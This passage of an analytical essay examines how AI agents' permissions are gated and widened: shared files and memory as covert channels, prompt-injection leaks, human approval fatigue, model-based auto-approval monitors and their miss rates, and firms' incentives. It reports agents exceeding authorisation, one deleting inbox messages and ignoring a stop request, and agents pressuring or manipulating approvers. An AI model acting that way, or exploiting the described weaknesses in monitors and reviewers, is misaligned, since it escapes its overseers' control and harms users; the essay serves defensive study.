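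In the leaks in Cowork and in the February exercise, the agent could send whole files or credentials directly, so it did not need a hidden channel. Hidden channels matter mostly once an operator has closed the easier routes.

### Agents in separate sandboxes

Sandboxes isolate agents from one another only if the agents share nothing that one can write and another can read. Suppose one agent can read the payroll and edit a shared planning document, but has no internet access. Another can read the planning document and email customers, but can't see the payroll. Each has sensible permissions, yet there is a route from the payroll to the customers:

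payroll → first agent → planning document → second agent → customers

When two agents together cause harm through actions the gate allows, a review of either agent alone would miss it. The number of possible links between agents also grows quickly as more are added. If ten agents can all read and write one folder, each can pass information to nine others, which makes 90 one-way links.

The shared material may be something nobody considers part of the agents' environment. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

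Memory can also link an agent to its own later sessions. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in those notes loads again every time the agent starts. *StegoMemory* (2026) reports that an agent's stored memory carried hidden information between two otherwise isolated sessions, in a test with made-up secrets and one memory system. Deleting the memory after each session would close this route, but the agent would start every task without what it had learned from earlier ones.

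Delegating work between agents can make an instruction planted in a web page more persuasive. A company may use a separate agent to read untrusted pages and return only the facts. If the planted instruction gets into that agent's report, the main agent may trust it more than it would trust the page, because the report came from one of the company's own agents.

### Why generality needs more routes

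A refund agent reads the order and the customer's message, and it can send a refund or a reply. With two sources and two outlets, information can flow through it in four ways, and one person can check them all in an afternoon. An office assistant with 20 sources and 10 outlets has 200 such paths, and each new source adds ten more. The Cowork leak showed that the rule-writer also has to consider every function at each outlet.

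A narrow agent needs few of a service's functions. If the refund agent needs only one function of the payment system, the gate can block the rest. The agent that bought a kettle needed a browser, an inbox and a means of payment, and its user couldn't have said beforehand which functions of each it would use. An agent for open-ended tasks therefore tends to receive access to whole services, and no one has examined most of their functions for that purpose.

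The functions can also change. Anthropic points out that the provider of a hosted tool can change what the tool does at any time after a company has approved it, whereas a company can inspect a tool on its own computers and keep the same version. A rule that was adequate when it was written may therefore come to allow something new, even if nobody has edited it.

An allowlist is still useful. An agent confined to ten addresses has far fewer ways to do harm than one with access to the whole internet, and someone can examine ten services. GitLab cites OpenAI's observation, made after the July incident, that agents are still limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with. But adding a service to the allowlist takes only one line, which is much less work than examining it.

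### What narrower access costs

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from giving them away. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles it. Anthropic considered the easier option of giving the agent a credential with few permissions, but decided this relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with it, and those assumptions become less safe as the model improves.

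This arrangement would have stopped the February theft if the cloud credentials had been in the vault. It prevents theft of a credential but not misuse, because the agent can still ask the proxy to make a harmful call. It wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak, because Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and the attacker supplied a different one. The operator must also build and maintain a connection for every service, and in Anthropic's experience, custom parts like these fail more often than standard ones.

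GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that keeps secrets away from agents that maintain software projects and gives them only narrow interfaces. GitHub assumed from the start that agents would misuse legitimate channels. The agent can read the project but can't change it, and its proposed changes wait in a buffer until it has finished. Conventional software then checks that each change has a permitted type, enforces a limit such as three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub acknowledges a fundamental trade-off between security and utility, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and project files.

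In July, the security firm Noma found a way to get past that combination. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent could read an organisation's private projects and post a comment on a public page. Instructions hidden in a public request led it to publish private material in that comment. Read-only access didn't prevent the leak, because the agent only had to read the material and post a comment, which was a permitted type of output. A filter that removes passwords and links would probably not have removed ordinary text.

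The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to the workflow's configuration. The two views are compatible. An agent that reads strangers' requests and can see private projects shouldn't also write in public, and the owner could have prevented the leak by restricting the agent to the public project. But then the agent couldn't have used the private code to answer a legitimate question.

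Read-only access is more useful against damage than against leaks. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent only reads a database than if it can change live data. Cowork offers an intermediate setting for folders that lets the agent read and edit files but not delete them. This reduces the harm from a mistake, although the agent can still ruin a file's contents by editing it. With strictly read-only access, someone else has to make every change the agent recommends.

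Information-flow control could have blocked the GitHub leak while still letting the agent read the private projects, because a label on the private text would have kept it out of a public comment. GitHub said in March that it planned rules based on whether material is public or private. The disadvantage of labels is that they spread from one confidential file to everything the agent writes after reading it, and then to the work of any agent that reads that output.

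Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated multi-agent systems that varied in size, connections and mix of agents, and found that better designs reduced the loss of useful work but couldn't fully prevent it. Their remedy is declassification, in which someone or something decides that a particular piece of information may go out despite its label. For example, an agent could tell a customer when their contract ends while the rest of the contract stays confidential.

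## How much protection does a human who approves the model's proposals add?

A person can consider what an upload or a comment is for, which a fixed rule can't do. This is the main reason to have the model only propose actions and let a person decide on each one. Software has to hold the action back until the person answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox. It didn't stop when she told it to, because her instruction was only more text for the model to read.

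### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company attributes the high approval rate largely to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they are asked to approve more actions.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If b is the share of proposals that a reviewer should refuse, the approval rate is:

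(1 − b) × (share of good proposals approved) + b × (share of bad proposals approved)

If 1% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them all, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. In an experiment by Yan, people who reviewed each action individually approved 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.4% of the actions that went beyond it. At the same 1% rate, such reviewers would approve about 94% of all proposals, close to Anthropic's first figure, while stopping more than half of the bad ones.

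Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so neither rate measures how much attention they pay to danger.

A better test is to plant proposals that a careful reviewer would certainly refuse and count how many get through. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence of fatigue.

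The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Experienced Claude Code users rely less on approving each step and interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of steps. Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood a task and is slowly writing the wrong program, but it does little to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

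### What the reviewer sees

Yan's reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, although they had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It asked for approval 18 times, and 7 of those requests went beyond the task. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Bad requests were also common, which probably kept the reviewers alert.

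Claude Code users often have to decide whether to approve a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' review of actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

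People approved actions that merely looked useful, even when the requests were readable. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, and 12 let it read private messages.

Yan also had another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as they arose, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. "Never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but the pattern suggests that a rule protects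 people mainly when it blocks an action without asking them.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can miss a harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

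Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These figures are self-reported, and the gap may reflect differences between the groups that the survey didn't measure.

A system could ask for approval less often by learning from the user's past answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just have been tired. Users also reduce the number of requests themselves by setting standing rules. A rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python permits almost anything in practice, and about 43% of active users of Claude Code's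 command-line version had such a rule as of June 2026, according to Anthropic.

### Replacing the reviewer

Anthropic has tried two ways of asking people for approval less often. One is the sandbox that cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer don't work inside it.

The other substitute, auto mode, gives the decision to another language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a proposed action passes through it:

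1. **Fixed rules approve the safest actions.** These include reading files and anything covered by the user's own narrow permissions.
2. **Another fixed rule approves edits inside the project.** The user can review and reverse most of these later.
3. **A model judges everything else.** It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again at greater length.

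The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. Adding the longer check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of overeager ones.

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but the 17% comes from only 52 overeager ones, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

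Because a language model makes the final judgement, auto mode isn't a deterministic gate, and the Command Gate theorem doesn't cover it. A small change in wording may change the model's answer. But the model can assess whether a request to tidy up old branches of a project extends to copies that colleagues use, which would be very hard to write as a rule. Users can also put fixed rules in front of the model, and those still apply.

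*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Part of the failure came from a fixed rule that the model never checks edits inside the project. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it did check, the model still missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

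Auto mode still did much better than people in Anthropic's test with planted commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and would have allowed only 6 that a tester stopped. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

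Its evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no approval step, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to block. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, not against auto mode.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts auto mode could recognise a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

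### Approval behind a gate

A person can also check actions that a deterministic gate has already allowed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares the two arrangements, but it measures only the gate with real models. Its results on human approval come from a simulation.

The measurements covered two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks containing planted instructions. The strictest gate limited the agent to the tools and values its task needed and blocked confidential data from leaving. Behind this gate, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of its 156 attacks and the larger model in 84%, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. A gate that only listed permitted tools let through 42% and 67%.

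All the attacks that got past the strictest gate involved one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. A person who knows the facts might notice the false statement, which a gate can't detect.

The simulated reviewer catches a bad proposal with probability:

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of harmless requests per task and represents fatigue. The number of earlier attempts and requests, k, represents an attacker wearing the reviewer down. When L is 0.6, the reviewer catches about 74% of bad proposals at first and about 36% after ten requests.

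Aljumaily and colleagues then simulated a fully compromised model that keeps submitting requests for approval. With no gate, it always eventually got a severe action approved, such as changing a machine's settings. Removing both kinds of decline only lowered the success rate to 92.6% of attacks. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, an agent that makes 22 of them has about a 90% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²²).

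A deterministic approval budget limits this. After a fixed number of requests in one task, software refuses all further ones without asking anybody.

| Requests allowed per task | Severe action, reviewer alone | Severe action, reviewer behind the strictest gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer behind the gate made no difference to severe actions, because the gate had already stopped them all. Reviewing lesser actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. A false report might get through in this sort of case.

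The researchers conclude that a human layer helps only behind a deterministic monitor. But in their own simulation, a reviewer without a monitor cut the success rate of a single attack that didn't adapt from 63% to 18%. The reviewer fails mainly when the agent can keep trying.

These figures depend on assumptions about people, and the simulated reviewer starts out far more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. But the case for a budget doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes will eventually approve something bad if the requests never stop. Claude Code has a related limit. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This restores the user's judgement but also gives a persistent agent a new person to ask, whereas a budget blocks further requests once it is used up.

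### An adviser that only answers questions

Approval relies on the person forming an independent view of the proposal, but the model usually supplies much of what that person knows about it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers the extreme case, an Oracle AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world through the people who act on them. If the system has a goal that depends on what happens next, it has a reason to choose answers for their effect on the reader. A more capable system would be better at predicting that effect.

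This can happen without malice. Suppose a company asks an Oracle whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and the Oracle's developers reward it for forecasts that come true. "Yes" may be the safer answer, because the company will then cancel its orders, which may cause the supplier to fail. A gate on the Oracle's actions would not block the answer, since answering is the one thing the Oracle is allowed to do.

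Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most Oracles to have an incentive to manipulate their users, and they propose two designs to counter this. In one, the system earns a reward only when software hides its answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened, so influencing a reader gains it nothing. This works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check. In the other, the system picks from a short list that people wrote beforehand. This leaves it little room to persuade, but it also can't suggest anything they hadn't thought of.

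The argument is strongest if the system has goals about the future and can predict its readers well. Current agents sometimes reason about whoever judges them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned about their scorer. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to sway a human approver directly by inventing people to pressure a software maintainer, but a careful human stopped the attempt.

An agent's explanations can also mislead an approver when the agent isn't trying to. In auto mode, a model judges the agent's actions, and Anthropic first removes everything the agent wrote to the user so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including those explanations along with the results of tool calls, the model did worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this was partly because of the agent's framing, although the longer text may also have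 made the case harder to follow. Human users normally see the agent's explanation just before they decide.

People may trust automated help too much even without any attempt to persuade them, a tendency called automation bias. Becker and colleagues found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower on projects they knew well, while the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. Both experiments used older tools, and newer ones may well save time and write safer code. The results matter for approval because people misjudged how well the work had gone, even though they had taken part in it.

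Yan's results suggest that an agent may need little persuasion to get overreach approved. The requests in that study described each action neutrally and didn't recommend approval, yet people who reviewed every action allowed 40% of the overreach. The study didn't test how much more a deliberately persuasive agent could get approved.

### When the approver can't judge the proposal

Even an attentive person may be unable to tell whether a long program is safe. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. When a person can't judge the code, their approval mostly reflects trust in the agent, although the approval was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

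An answer can be easy to check even when it is very hard to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. The same can be true of much larger problems, such as proofs found by machine. A conventional program checks the steps of the xv6 proof, for example, so a reviewer has to judge only the theorem and its assumptions.

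The advantage depends on having an exact statement of success that covers everything the approver cares about, which most programs lack. Tests are easy to run, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent that writes both the program and its tests may make the same mistake in each. Business advice is even harder to check, because the company may not learn for years whether it was good and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

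Software can sometimes turn a proposal a person can't judge into one they can. For example, it could run a script on a copy of the user's files and then show the prompt "Delete these 14 files?", which is much easier to answer than a request to run the script. The person still has to trust that the copy behaves like the real system and that the script will do the same thing when it runs again. The software could avoid the second problem by applying only the approved changes instead of rerunning the script.

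If an action is easy to undo, the person can also judge it after seeing the result. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to reverse its actions. A person can undo edits to a document or a draft database but can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so they need to judge those actions beforehand.

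## Why do permissions widen, and does competition force it?

Many developers would give agents more freedom if they could limit and undo the agents' actions, but agents often gain that freedom without either safeguard. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine.

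Anthropic treats the risk as a product of two quantities:

expected loss = chance of a failure × damage if it happens

Better training and safeguards have made agents less likely to cause harm, but the damage they could do, called the blast radius, grows as they gain abilities and access. If the chance of harm falls to a tenth of what it was while the damage grows twentyfold, the expected loss doubles. Anthropic's case for wider access therefore depends heavily on the benefits. Agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so organizations give up more by not using them.

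A firm may widen an agent's permissions because that makes the agent more useful, or because it would otherwise lose customers to a rival. A cautious firm acting alone can resist the first pressure, but the second is much harder to resist.

### The argument that tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that AI systems which only give advice won't stay that way. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested building very capable AI as a tool. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. An agent also calculates which action would work best, but then carries it out. Karnofsky thought engineers could simply leave out that last step.

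Branwen's economic argument is that the person who approves the results becomes the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the AI becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Say an agent takes eight minutes to prepare a refund letter and a clerk takes two minutes to check it, so h is 0.2. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, the process becomes only 4.8 times faster, and the clerk now accounts for 96% of the time. No agent could make the process more than five times faster while the clerk still needs two minutes. The firm therefore gains more from removing the clerk as the agent gets faster.

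The person who approves an AI's actions may stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing program's human partner, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice.

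Branwen's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

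The economic argument applies directly to permissions, because approval takes time however clever the agent is. The argument about intelligence is a much weaker reason to widen permissions, because an agent can choose its data and run many of its experiments in a sandbox, without access to a company's payments or email. The freedom to act is also an advantage only if the agent uses it well, so an owner who doubts that it will may do better with a gate that removes some of its options.

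Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, likewise attributes the labs' work on agents to business sense and users' demand. Much of that demand would exist even if only one company sold agents.

### Comprehensive AI Services

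In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that people would want very capable AI for almost everything but denied that this required a general agent. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. People value an AI system for the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. To meet new demands, society needs a general ability to develop new services, but the systems that develop them can be separate from the services. A company could have one service for refunds and another for scheduling, and have a third developed when it needed one, without any agent having access to everything.

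This arrangement also makes checking easier, because engineers can test each component separately, compare competing proposals, and have one system check another's output for faults.

Drexler expected competition to lead to direct AI control of tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance or financial trading, where a delay can lose the contest. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person can pick from a short list quickly, and can approve in advance a strategy that includes fast automatic responses. Drexler therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority without falling behind competitors.

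This reply works best when the decisions are few and important, but much office work consists of many small decisions, none of them urgent. If an assistant asks forty questions while booking a trip, the user might as well book it themselves. The user could approve a plan at the start, but open-ended tasks don't have a complete plan at that point.

Drexler was also arguing mainly against superintelligent agents that rewrite themselves. His model allows agents with stable, limited tasks. He thought people would probably build the more general kind anyway unless someone prevented it. He considered agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem.

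*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many tasks. After reading the report, the essay's author had pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task. A translation service trained that way couldn't make payments, because it would never have learned how. Today a translation service and a coding agent may use the same model, and only the wrapper makes one narrower than the other.

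Foundation models make bounded services easy to build, because developers can start with a general model and restrict its tools. But developers can also remove those restrictions easily. Giving a refund bot access to email once meant developing new software, and may now take one line of configuration. Drexler was probably right that bounded services can meet much of the demand, but firms that choose them have to keep deciding not to widen the services' permissions.

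### How access widens in practice

Anthropic's Cowork shows how a boundary can move for ordinary product reasons. In the first version, Claude's main program ran entirely inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant it an exception. With this design, Anthropic removed a weakness found in Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, so a planted instruction or a tired user can let a command through.

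But Anthropic later moved the main program out of the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks Claude's code can reach.

Anthropic also moved local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. It says that they were harder to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and that some needed local databases they couldn't reach from inside. Anthropic now treats the connectors like any other software a user might install, relying on administrators to decide which ones to allow instead of containing them within a hard boundary. Anthropic's reasons for the move would matter even to a company with no competitors.

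Users may remove a boundary altogether if it gets in the way. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off rules that are too narrow, and they note that people in high-stakes settings tend to write such rules. The warning is based on observations from field tests, but they don't say how often developers switched the protection off.

If users often disable strict policies, a strict policy can protect less than a looser one. Suppose a strict policy stops 99% of harmful actions, but half of its users disable it. Across all users, it stops about 50%. A looser policy that stops 80% of harmful actions, and that 90% of users keep, would stop 72%.

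Figures on how many agents run without checks are incomplete. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post on a study by Anthropic, reports that 80% of tool calls made through the company's public API had some safeguard, leaving a fifth with none, and that 73% had some human involvement. The 80% counts any safeguard, however weak. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, according to The Decoder, so the averages largely describe coding.

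In the August–September 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. Among the developers surveyed, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, and 21% did the same for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

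Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate by using more safeguards, and they tended to review requests less closely. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, but they give little support to the idea that people naturally become stricter as the stakes rise.

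Some products make it harder for anyone but the user to widen access. Claude Code has a mode that skips ordinary permission requests, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends only in isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines. A downloaded project can't switch this mode on. If its settings specify this mode, the session starts with manual approval instead.

### When the firm bears a fifth of the loss

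A firm may also widen access because other people would bear most of the damage from an accident. Suppose wider access for an agent is worth $2 million a year to a firm but brings a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500 million. The firm would bear $100 million of that cost, and its customers and the public would bear the rest.

- The firm's expected loss: 1% × $100 million = $1 million
- Society's expected loss, including the firm's: 1% × $500 million = $5 million

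The firm gains $2 million and expects to lose $1 million, so it widens access. Society as a whole expects to be $3 million worse off. In general, with a benefit B, a probability p, a total loss L and a share s that the firm bears, a firm that maximises its expected profit widens access if:

B > p × s × L

Here the two sides are equal when s is 40%, so a liability law that made the firm pay for more than 40% of the damage would change its decision.

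Liability can also lead the firm to buy a better gate. Suppose one costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1% without making the agent less useful.

| Choice | Firm's expected gain if it bears a fifth of the loss | If it bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access narrow | 0 | 0 |
| Widen without the gate | $1.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Widen with the gate | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |

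A firm that bears a fifth of the loss cuts its losses by only $0.9 million if it installs a $1 million gate, so it doesn't install one. A firm that bears all of the loss cuts its losses by $4.5 million and installs the gate. The last column also shows the result for society, which does best with wider access and a gate.

Full liability doesn't help if the firm can't pay. A company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is still $1 million whatever a court orders. Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million would fix this, provided the premium depended on the agent's access. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be $5 million a year without the gate and $0.5 million with it. An insurer that charged every firm the same premium would remove the reason to buy the gate.

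The insurer also has to estimate the 1% probability of an accident. If the full loss is insured and no gate is on offer, the firm will widen access when the insurer's estimate is below 0.4%. An insurer that put the probability at 0.3% would charge $1.5 million, and the firm would widen access. Distinguishing 0.3% from 1% requires many comparable cases, and large accidents caused by agents are still too rare and too varied to provide them.

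### Rivalry or plain usefulness?

The firm in this example has no rivals, so competition isn't needed to explain why access widens. A rival can make things worse, though. Suppose two identical firms have widened access, and each now bears the full cost of its own accidents. This time the gate slows the agent down, and if only one firm uses it, customers worth $4 million a year move to its rival. The table shows one firm's expected result.

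| | Rival uses the gate | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the gate | $0.5 million | −$3.5 million |
| Firm doesn't | $1.0 million | −$3.0 million |

The firm does better without the gate whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither uses the gate and each expects to lose $3 million, although each could have gained $0.5 million if both had used it. Liability alone no longer solves the problem, because the $4 million in customers at stake outweighs the $3.5 million that the gate would save the firm, net of its cost. A rule requiring both firms to use the gate solves it.

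This trap depends on customers leaving because of the gate. If they prefer a safer agent, or don't notice the delay, competition does no harm and may even encourage firms to keep the gate.

There is little direct evidence that competition caused any particular permission to widen. Anthropic cites productivity as the reason for its own developers' access, and how well the product works as the reason for the changes to Cowork. Mondl and colleagues describe developers who wanted an agent that could do its job. These reasons all concern usefulness, but a company has little incentive to admit that a competitor pushed it into taking a risk, and competition may be part of why it wants a more reliable product.

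Individual workers may feel some competitive pressure too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. The survey didn't establish whether these doubts led anyone to loosen an agent's permissions.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in agents' autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The rest was unexplained. This is evidence against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice, because if it did, those doing the same kind of work should give their agents similar autonomy.

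Rival products also ship with opposite settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, describes OpenCode as permissive by default, with no sandbox enforced by the operating system. OpenCode lets the agent do almost anything within the project and asks for approval mainly when the agent tries to leave the project, tries to read a file that usually holds secrets, or gets stuck in a loop. OpenAI's Codex takes the opposite approach. OpenCode also has a second permission engine that denies actions by default, so the movement isn't all towards looser rules. The two products may attract different users, but both approaches are evidently viable in the market.

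The best evidence that competition doesn't inevitably widen permissions comes from agents that companies already use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the systems with data on this point, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance-approval agent, for example, always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

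Many of these agents were used in finance and technology, where competition is strong. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited autonomy to keep the agents reliable. A company whose agent often makes mistakes loses customers, so competition can favour tight limits as well as loose ones.

That explanation also suggests the limits may not last. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models that weren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are much weaker than today's. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement could survive as a deliberate design choice. But if poor reliability was the main reason for it, better models will remove much of that reason, even where the possible damage is as large as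 before.

Limiting an agent's steps doesn't limit its access either. In the same survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent can leak a file in one step. Many of the interviewed teams did restrict access, for instance by making it read-only or by giving the agent the same permissions as the user it served. But they generally put correctness ahead of security and relied on such restrictions to provide security as a by-product.

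Anthropic also held back an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. This shows that a company with strong competitors can still turn down revenue. But Anthropic expected to release models with similar abilities more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had matured, so this was a delay. Waiting is also easier for a company near the front than for one trying to catch up.

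Usefulness therefore explains most of the documented widening of permissions. Firms also have a reason to widen them because losses are shared unequally. Competition probably speeds this up, particularly where a gate causes delays that customers notice.

### A gate for every broker

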